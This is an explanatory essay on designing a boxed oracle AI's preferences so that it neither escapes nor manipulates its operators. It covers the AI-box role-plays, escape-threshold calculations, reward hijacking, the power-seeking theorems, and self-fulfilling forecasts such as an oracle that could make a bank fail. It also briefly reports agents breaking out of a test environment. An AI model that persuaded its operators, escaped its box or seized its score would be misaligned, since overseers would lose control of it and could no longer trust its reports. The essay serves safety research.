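# Designing an AI's preferences so that it does not seek to leave its box or manipulate its operators

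## What is being asked of a boxed AI's preferences?

An AI box is a set of physical and software barriers that leave an AI only a narrow channel to the outside world, often just text on a screen. An oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. An operator is a person who asks the questions, reads the answers and controls the box. Writers on AI safety usually discuss boxes and oracles together, and Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that studying oracles sometimes just means studying boxed oracles. Boxing an oracle is appealing because an AI without hands, a network connection or money seems unable to do much damage, while its answers could still be very valuable.

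In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume for the sake of argument that the box is perfect, but point out that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently knowledgeable AI might trick, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers that eventually lead to its release. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore divide the problem into keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out.

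Designers can limit what the AI is able to do, or shape what it prefers. A preference framework is the rule that determines which outcomes an agent ranks above others, whether or not the agent has feelings. It may be a utility function, a reward scheme or a training objective.

### From guarding the box to shaping preferences

The best-known evidence that barriers alone might fail is a pair of role-plays from 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept meeting people who were certain that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay if the gatekeeper didn't release him. He lists two games, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out, the second after about four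 hours by his estimate.

Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or threaten real harm, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither side reveals what was said. In a mailing-list message that July, Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that people who read a transcript would conclude that they would have held out where the gatekeeper did not.

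That secrecy also means nobody else can check what worked, and the web page with the protocol describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The later record is mixed. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that Yudkowsky won three of five games. Tuxedage reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, another player described losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that loss pointed out that a real operator, unlike the gatekeeper, could sleep on an argument and ask other people about it. The protocol bars the gatekeeper from consulting friends and lets the AI player skip over any week set aside for reflection.

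So the role-plays are poor evidence about how often a careful institution would release an AI, but they do count against the claim that a person who feels certain of refusing will refuse. They also test only whether the gatekeeper openly and voluntarily releases the AI, so a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine from it has not lost under the rules.

Research specifically on oracles developed about a decade later at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) surveyed methods for controlling an oracle. Armstrong gave a shorter survey in a chapter the following year, where he sorted the methods into three groups. Capability control restricts what the oracle can do or transmit. Checks and balances are meant to catch bad behaviour early, for instance by verifying a random sample of answers chosen only after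 the oracle has given them. Motivational control shapes the oracle's goals.

Armstrong's capability measures include a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), explosives around it, a concrete bunker, and an output limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". He prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an oracle might hack a sophisticated lock but has no body with which to break down a wall. He recommends the physical measures in every case but thinks they are insufficient. Engineers already know roughly how to build them, and the measures don't protect operators from the content of the answers. He therefore expects most of the remaining gains to come from motivational control, which he calls a problem of "reverse ethics", in which designers know roughly what conduct they want and have to find the motives that would produce it.

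Armstrong also argued that an oracle is easier to specify than an AI that acts freely in the world. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build very different values into an autonomous AI, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. A specification that leaves out human ethics should be much shorter. The argument is strong, but Armstrong qualifies it heavily in his chapter. He judges that writing a utility function for an oracle is not much simpler than writing one for an unconfined AI, and that anyone who could do the first could probably do the second. An oracle could be simpler to describe and still be about as hard to build if its specification is short in English but long in code. "Stays confined" is two words, but someone still has to define the oracle and the box, and say why waste heat may leave the box but a laser beam may not.

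Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then classified oracles alongside "genies" that carry out commands, "sovereigns" that pursue their own goals, and "tools". According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either a tool that is not agent-like or a rational agent that can act only by answering. A pocket calculator is an oracle of the first kind, superhuman within its narrow range but raising no concern about its motives. The difficulties below concern oracles that are agents, including any that became agents through training.

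### Three demands

According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, the AI's preference framework should give it no incentive to leave the box or to manipulate the operators or the outside world. The framework should also give it an incentive to answer accurately, or to do whatever else its designers put it in the box to do.

Designers can achieve any two of these, at least on paper. For example, if they give up on accuracy, they can reward the oracle equally whatever it prints. It then gains nothing from escaping or persuading anyone, but it also has no incentive to answer accurately.

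Suppose instead that an oracle's preferences don't rule out influencing people. It gets no points for being released and one point for each correct answer, for as long as the operators keep asking. This oracle does best by staying in its box and answering correctly. It also does well by steering its operators towards easy questions, or by making them so dependent on it that they never dare turn it off.

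The remaining combination is an oracle that answers accurately and leaves people's beliefs alone, but has no objection to leaving the box. If it is rewarded more for better answers, it has a reason to exploit a flaw in the box's software to reach more data and faster computers, and it can do so without persuading anybody. All three sketches use terms that still need definitions, especially "release" and "influence", so they are only relatively easy.

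The three demands conflict because an oracle that is rewarded for accuracy and gives useful answers can affect its own reward through its readers. A forecast is accurate when it matches something in the world, so rewarding accuracy makes the oracle's reward depend on events. An answer is useful when people read it and act on it, so usefulness makes events depend on the answer. If the reward didn't depend on events, the oracle would have no reason to be right, and if people couldn't act on its answers, nobody would benefit from them.

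Arbital finds a similar tension in the channel and treats it as the central difficulty of boxing. The channel has to be too narrow for the AI to manipulate its operators, yet still carry information that can affect large events. Its example is an oracle that reports only whether prespecified theorems have proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axiomatic basis of mathematics. It seems possible to extract that information safely, but nobody knows how to use it to avert a catastrophe.

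### The one-question model

Armstrong and O'Rourke model the escape problem as a very small Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A reward is a number that scores how well things went by the agent's standard. The model covers a single episode, a bounded period whose rewards are settled before the next one begins.

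The episode opens just after a human has asked a question. The oracle picks one output from the set

{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

Each of the ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ ends the episode with a reward below the maximum. The output e eventually leads to the oracle's release, which carries the maximum reward, so an agent that maximises reward chooses e. Making the oracle better at predicting does not help, because a better predictor is also better at recognising which output is e.

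The model is deterministic, so e always works. Real persuasion can fail, so we should compare expected rewards, meaning the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. We can scale the rewards so that release is worth 1, and assume the best honest answer is worth 0.9. If an attempt at persuasion succeeds with probability *p* and earns *r* when it fails, its expected reward is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. If a failed attempt earns nothing, persuasion beats honesty only if *p* exceeds 0.9, which is unlikely. But if the manipulative answer is also fairly good and still earns 0.85 when persuasion fails, the threshold drops to one third. The incentive to manipulate therefore depends both on how gullible the operators are and on how much accuracy the attempt sacrifices, which is very little if the oracle can include persuasion in otherwise sound advice.

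Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its outputs would free it. They choose these pessimistic assumptions because nobody knows how powerful such systems will become or how easily people can be persuaded, and a design that is safe in the worst case should be safe in milder ones. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it provides no evidence that any actual system has such an output available or would recognise it.

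### Paying for accuracy

What the designers would like is a reward that makes the true answer the oracle's best choice. For numerical forecasts the standard instrument is a proper scoring rule. Let *F* be the quantity in question, say a company's share price in three months, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. A scoring rule *S*(*F*, *o*) is proper when its expected value is highest at *o* = E(*F*), where E(*F*) is the expectation of *F* given what the oracle believes. A common example is the quadratic score,

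*S*(*F*, *o*) = −(*F* − *o*)².

The penalty is the square of the error. To see why honesty pays, expand the expected score:

E[−(*F* − *o*)²] = −Var(*F*) − (E(*F*) − *o*)².

The variance Var(*F*) measures how uncertain the quantity is. If the answer has no effect on *F*, the oracle cannot change that term. The second term is never positive, and it reaches zero only when *o* equals E(*F*). Suppose the price will be 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, so E(*F*) is 3. Answering 3 gives an expected score of −21, answering 5 gives −25, and answering 10 gives −70.

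The argument assumes that the answer does not affect *F*. Once investors read the forecast and trade on it, both Var(*F*) and E(*F*) may depend on *o*, and the proof no longer guarantees that the highest-scoring answer is the honest one.

One crude way to restore the condition is to switch the oracle off as soon as it has produced its answer, and only then let anyone read it. In the model, the episode ends before e can have any effect, so release never brings a reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this oracle is safe but call it totally useless. Its reward has to be settled before the share price is known, so the reward can't depend on accuracy, and every output earns the same. The safety is also limited. The oracle has no reason to either choose or avoid e, so the operators are relying on e being a rare string that an indifferent system is unlikely to produce by accident. As a remedy,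 Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the counterfactual oracle, which is scored for accuracy only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden from everyone.

The quadratic score also makes the model's main premise less obvious. Armstrong and O'Rourke stipulate that release is worth more to the AI than any ordinary answer, but the score's maximum is zero, and a perfect forecast earns that without leaving the box. The case for expecting a system rewarded only for forecasts to prefer release rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival, resources and control.

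## Why would a system that only answers questions want to leave?

An honest oracle seldom has the perfect forecast needed for the maximum quadratic score. In the share-price example, its best answer had an expected score of only −21. Suppose a database outside the box holds evidence that would move the oracle's probability of the high price from 0.3 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Its expected score would then be −9 in either case. So an oracle whose only goal is to forecast well could raise its expected score by 12 points by gaining access to that database.

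A question-answering system that wanted to leave would be a small example of instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears unless designers specifically counteract it, without implying anything about feelings. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that many if not all of the proposed aims are forms of power, since survival, resources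 and information all make an agent better able to get what it wants.

An oracle could score higher if it had faster computers, easier questions, or control over the computer that records its score. With that control, it could get full marks for any answer. It may also need to stay switched on if its reward accumulates over many questions.

The oracle can act on any of this without wanting freedom. It only has to search for the output with the highest expected reward, using a model of the world that includes its own outputs and how people react to them. The argument doesn't apply to a program that computes predictions but never ranks its outputs by their consequences, because that program doesn't do this search.

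People often conflate three claims about power. The weakest is that power is useful for most goals. A stronger claim is that an agent choosing optimally would seek power, and a much stronger one is that the systems developers actually train will do so.

### When an attempt pays

The 90% threshold from the persuasion example is one case of a general rule. Let *S* be its expected reward for staying, *W* its reward after a successful escape and *L* its reward after a failed one. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* pays when

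*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*, or equivalently when *p* > (*S* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

With the earlier rewards of 0.9 for staying, 1 for a successful escape and 0 for a failed one, an oracle that expects to be caught one time in five stays, because trying to leave is worth only 0.8 on average. It would try to leave only if it expected to be caught less than one time in ten, though other circumstances can change this threshold considerably.

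| Situation | Staying | Success | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 questions; failure means permanent shutdown | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 questions; failure costs one question | 90 | 100 | 89.1 | about 8% |
| Replacement after 10 questions, or 100 questions if free | 9 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| One question that is hard to answer from inside | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
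| One question, with a heavy penalty for failure | 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 99% |

A longer horizon alone doesn't change the threshold, the chance of success above which an escape attempt is worthwhile, because it multiplies the rewards for staying and escaping equally. The threshold drops if failure isn't final. If the operators respond to a failed attempt by patching the hole and carrying on, the oracle loses 0.9 points, whereas success would have gained it 10. The threshold also drops if the oracle's time in the box is due to end soon anyway. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed and loses the oracle nothing, any chance of success is enough.

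Multiplying every reward by a thousand does not change an oracle's incentive to leave, since only the ratios between rewards matter. An oracle that already earns 0.99 out of a possible 1 in its box would need a 99% chance of success to make escape worthwhile, so a very accurate oracle has little to gain by leaving. But the questions people most want to ask an oracle are hard, and it would do poorly on them without more data or computing power.

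Impatience raises the threshold again. Suppose the oracle values each later reward at a fraction γ of the one before, and an escape attempt takes as long as one question, during which the oracle receives no reward. If failure means permanent shutdown, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success, *p*, exceeds 0.9/γ. At γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 91%. At γ = 0.9, it reaches 100%, and a more impatient oracle would not leave even if success were certain. Designs based on short episodes try to use this effect.

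### Taking over the score

The table assumes that a free oracle still earns its points by answering well, but it might do better by taking over the computer that keeps the score. It could rewrite the program that calculates its reward, or leave the program alone and feed it a false share price. Both are forms of reward hijacking, also called wireheading. (Moving the share price itself is a separate problem, which arises even if nobody can touch the scoring.)

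Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have a reason to intervene in how its reward is provided, even if its designers meant the reward only as information about something else. They consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. When the designers send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent has to work out what earned it. One hypothesis is that its goal is to bring about the state of the world that satisfied them, and another is that its goal is to have the reward sent. Every reward the agent has received fits both hypotheses, so its observations can't rule out the second.

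An oracle might be unsure whether its goal is to forecast accurately or to maximize the number in the register that stores its score. Both goals call for the same behavior as long as the scoring system works properly. The oracle can test which goal is right only by interfering with the register, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to interfere. Operators could not resolve that uncertainty by punishing the attempts they catch. The oracle would expect a low score after a failed attempt if accurate forecasts were what mattered, but also if only the number mattered and somebody had just lowered it.

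Even after hijacking its score, an oracle would have a reason to keep the operators away from its computer, because the score would stay high only until someone reset it. Cohen and Hutter concluded in an article for the technology news site The Decoder that humanity's survival is probably incompatible with deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent, which is software that learns by adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward.

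That conclusion depends on the kind of agent. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that plans in an unknown environment with a goal it has learned. Their argument rests on a few assumptions, including that the agent gives the register hypothesis enough weight to act on and treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue. Many trained systems don't obviously fit this description. A language model usually receives no reward once it is in use. Rewards adjusted its parameters during training, and the resulting model may or may not care about reward. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to an oracle deliberately built to maximise a score it continues to receive. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways of avoiding the problem, including myopia and imitation learning, but have reservations about all of them.

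### What the power-seeking theorems prove

So far the oracle's objective has been known. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the best-known formal work on power-seeking, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what can be predicted when the objective is unknown. They fix an environment, leave its rewards unspecified, and ask which actions would be optimal under most possible reward functions. The environment has a finite number of states and is a Markov decision process, the kind of model Armstrong and O'Rourke used for the one-question oracle.

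Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* could collect. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* to begin with, because the agent has no control over it. The expectation E averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

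Turner and colleagues make "most" precise by taking a reward function and counting the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids shutdown. With a thousand possible final states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one shuffle in a thousand.

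The general theorems replace this count with a symmetry condition. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of all the options after another, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but the points are replaced with arbitrary rewards, it is still optimal under most reward functions for Pac-Man to avoid being eaten straight away.

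This might apply to a box. If the outside world offers a copy of every long-run situation available inside, and more, being outside will be better under most shuffles. But the theorems concern optimal behaviour in environments that the agent can fully observe. They also need the options to match closely, which Turner and colleagues say irregular randomness can prevent. An escape attempt with an 80% chance of success has this kind of randomness, and the threshold formula handles it better than the theorems do.

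The option with more power is also not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, yet the less powerful route is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. The more powerful route keeps an extra final state within reach, but under most reward functions that state isn't useful and the route is a detour. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that designers usually try to pick a good reward function, which makes some shuffles of the reward function more likely than others.

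### The critics and the replies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that this tells us much about what agents will do. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one at the expense of the rest. Thorstad argues that supporting fears of catastrophe would require showing that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

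He makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' results for this. One is that avoiding shutdown differs from taking resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and an agent could want to stay switched on so it can help people.

Another objection is that designers could change the count by adding harmless states. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to keep an AI out of trouble, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Designers could likewise add thousands of virtual rooms to the inside of a box until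 the count favoured staying, but nobody would feel much safer.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. How easily an agent could have had different values depends on its training, which Turner and colleagues' model leaves out.

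The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached similar conclusions in "Instrumental Divergence". By Thorstad's account, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open, but doubts that disempowering people would help them do this, since it would leave them with fewer agents to deal with. Gallow also warns that if power simply means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful becomes true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

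Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the thesis. He drops Turner and colleagues' assumption that goals are sums of discounted rewards, and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. In his framework an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He draws the agent's utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

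This answers part of Gallow's complaint, because it shows that agents would seek power even when they must give something up for it. But Tarsney acknowledges that real-world choices are rarely so neat. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes expects a utility of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second, while an agent that is happy with only one expects 1/2 and 3/5. The two agents prefer different positions, so neither position is more powerful for both.

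Staying and leaving may be just as hard to rank for an oracle. If an escaped oracle could still do everything it could do in the box, it would have at least as many options. But people might refuse to question an escaped oracle, and one that values being asked questions would then lose something by leaving. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may predict little in a world where power remains divided and seeking it requires large sacrifices.

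These criticisms seem right about the theorems as forecasts, but they do much less to weaken the case for worrying about an oracle built to maximise a score. Its designers wrote the scoring rule, so nobody has to treat its goals as randomly drawn. The designers can ask directly whether gaining access to more data, or to the scoring computer, would raise the oracle's expected score enough to justify the risk of trying. If so, an optimal agent with no other goals would try. Thorstad's bank example suggests that the designers could avoid this by giving the oracle something else to care about. Tarsney likewise concedes that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh the usefulness of power.

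### From optimal agents to trained ones

Training could still produce a system that seeks power, even if nobody intended it. Thorstad considers two ways this might happen. Designers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Or a system may learn a goal that worked in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys, for instance, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

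He also reports asking OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that such a model understands what people would object to, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do when it is in the middle of a difficult task and has a way to escape.

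Thorstad also uses the permanent disempowerment of humanity as his standard, which is a far more extreme outcome than leaving a box. A system that would never harm anyone for extra computing power might still bypass a firewall to finish its work, much as people who would never rob a bank sometimes borrow a colleague's password. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 while trying to do well on a security benchmark. The theorems cannot show how often training produces systems like that, because they describe optimal behaviour and not how a system acquires its goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have extended this work to trained agents, but Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to the extensions too.

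## Does rewarding accuracy itself give an oracle a reason to shape events?

An oracle can raise its score without tampering with the computer that records it, if publishing its forecast changes the event being forecast. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of forecast performative prediction in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of drivers who clog a route after hearing that it is the fastest.

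Oskar Morgenstern raised this worry in 1928, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). He argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true. The question for an oracle is whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would choose such a forecast.

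Forecasts can change people's behaviour even when nobody designed them to. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people did the same choice task over five rounds, and after each round they learned what an AI had predicted and what had happened. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour shifted towards its predictions. That AI wasn't searching for predictions that would come true, but an oracle that did could use the same tendency deliberately.

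### A bank run

Suppose an oracle announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors all rush to withdraw their money. Depositors trust the oracle, so the announcement affects what they do, and the actual probability of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

The designers use the quadratic score from earlier, here written as a loss to be minimised. The oracle loses (1 − *p*)² if the run happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so its expected loss is

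*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

As before, the loss is the squared error of the forecast plus the variance of the outcome, which is *f*(1 − *f*) for an event that either happens or doesn't.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.154 |
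| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only forecast that equals the probability it produces is 0.5, and it gets the worst score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score best, though each is off by ten percentage points. Announcing 0.1 instead of 0 wouldn't correct the error, because it would make some depositors nervous and raise the probability to 0.18.

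The oracle therefore chooses whether the bank is likely to survive or fail, although its objective doesn't refer to banks. In this example, announcing 0 and announcing 1 both have an expected loss of 0.10. But if announcing a certain run made one 95% likely instead of 90%, the expected loss for announcing 1 would fall to 0.05, and the oracle would do best by making the bank likely to fail. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in which a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The company goes bankrupt because of the prediction, and the system gets full reward.

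### Several honest answers, or none

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still right after people have reacted to it, meaning *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such forecasts are also called self-fulfilling or self-confirming. If *f* is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because a continuous curve from [0, 1] to [0, 1] has to meet the diagonal. If the curve's slope also has an absolute value below 1 everywhere, there is exactly one.

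If the probability of an outcome doesn't change continuously with the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine policymakers who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. In their example, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because a forecast of 50% or less is followed by an outbreak and a higher one is not.

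Perdomo shows that randomising avoids this problem. A forecaster that tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and 51% would see outbreaks about half the time, so its forecasts would be roughly right on average. More generally, he proves that however people react to forecasts, a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated ones, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. But he also shows that calibrated forecasts can have the worst squared loss available. The bank's fixed point is a small example.

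Perdomo's distinction between stable and optimal forecasters explains how both can be true. A forecaster is performatively stable if no other forecaster would have scored better on the events its own forecasts produced. It is performatively optimal if no other forecaster would score better on the events that other forecaster's forecasts would produce. For the bank, 0.5 is stable because it makes the chance of a run 50%, and no other forecast scores better at that chance. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1.

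When there are several fixed points, meaning predictions that would come true if announced, an honest oracle still has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that the true probability, so all three answers are perfectly calibrated. Their expected quadratic losses are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09. An oracle that minimized this loss and could announce only fixed points would reject 0.8 and be indifferent between 0.1, which makes the startup very likely to fail, and 0.9, which makes it very likely to succeed.

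Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that asking the oracle to choose the fixed point that is best for people would mean giving it human values, which designers hoped to avoid by building an oracle. They see some reason for optimism because people tend to change their plans when they hear that those plans will end badly, so a forecast that stays true after people read it will often be one they like. But Rubi and Johannes also note that when everyone expects share prices to fall, selling can be sensible for each investor. Withdrawing money during a bank run is sensible for the same reason, so this protection fails in the bank case.

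### How far does the best-scoring forecast stray?

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bank example isn't an isolated case. Its results concern a forecaster that knows how people will react and maximises its expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the forecaster's true belief gets the highest expected score when forecasts have no effect), there is a case whose only fixed point isn't the highest-scoring forecast. If the reaction *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

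Under the quadratic loss, shifting the forecast by a small amount δ from a fixed point adds a squared error proportional to δ². It also changes the variance by an amount proportional to δ, which is much larger when δ is small. So a slight shift towards the more predictable side almost always lowers the expected loss. The exceptions are fixed points where *f* is flat or where the probability is exactly one half, since variance peaks there. The bank's fixed point is at one half, but its variance falls faster than its squared error rises as the forecast moves away, so a shift still lowers the expected loss.

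The distortion is milder when the forecast has less influence on the event. For example, if *f*(*p*) = 0.56 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is 0.70, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.77, and the event then happens with probability 0.71. The oracle's expected loss falls only from 0.210 to 0.207, an improvement that an imprecise optimiser might never find. If *f* is a straight line with a slope above one half, however, the expected loss is concave in *p*, so the best forecast is always 0 or 1. The danger is therefore greatest for an oracle that people trust a lot.

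Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible outcomes, the right scoring rule can keep the error as small as the designers like, provided they know a limit on how strongly *f* responds to the forecast. But the reward for accuracy has to vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might stand to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. Such a rule also favours some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

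They also simulated 1,000 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, scored with the quadratic rule, and obtained results for 948. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. Because these toy worlds were randomly generated, the results show that sizeable errors don't require a contrived example, but they are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

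A year earlier, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation. He constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it, in a model that allows for audits.

### Would training produce such a forecaster?

All of these results depend on the oracle taking its influence into account when it chooses a forecast. A model trained on historical records has no examples in which its answer changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes note that an honest reporter and a score maximiser would do equally well on those records. They expect honest reporting to have an advantage because it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate probabilities, but the maximiser also has to work out what to announce.

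Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways the maximiser could arise anyway. A model might learn to search over possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models whose forecasts came true and discard the rest, which rewards influence even if no training step does. A model trained only on past events might start to use its influence once it is deployed and recognises that it has some. The scoring-rule theorems can't settle which of these happens, because that is an empirical question.

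### Ignoring the forecast's effect

One proposed repair is to adjust the forecast as though it had no influence. The trainer takes the outcomes that followed the last forecast, finds the best forecast for those outcomes, announces it and repeats. If the bank's oracle starts by announcing 0, its next forecasts are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, gradually approaching 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this procedure and several related ones lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets with many small traders also end up close to fixed points.

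The oracle becomes honest, and the procedure does not select fixed points for their predictability. But the oracle's score gets steadily worse, and a run on the bank becomes five times as likely as it was after the forecast of 0. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the procedure reaches. In the founder example, Heitzig's formula leads any starting forecast between 0.1 and 0.8 down to 0.1, and any above 0.8 to 0.9. In the Covid-19 example, the procedure never settles because the forecast keeps swinging between certainty of an outbreak and certainty of none.

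Some designers would go further and keep the oracle's influence out of its rewards or training. The counterfactual oracle does this by scoring only answers that nobody has read. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training in which the effects of deployed answers never shape the model. Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the founder will read it, and so the answer describes a world she isn't in.

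### Asking about each decision separately

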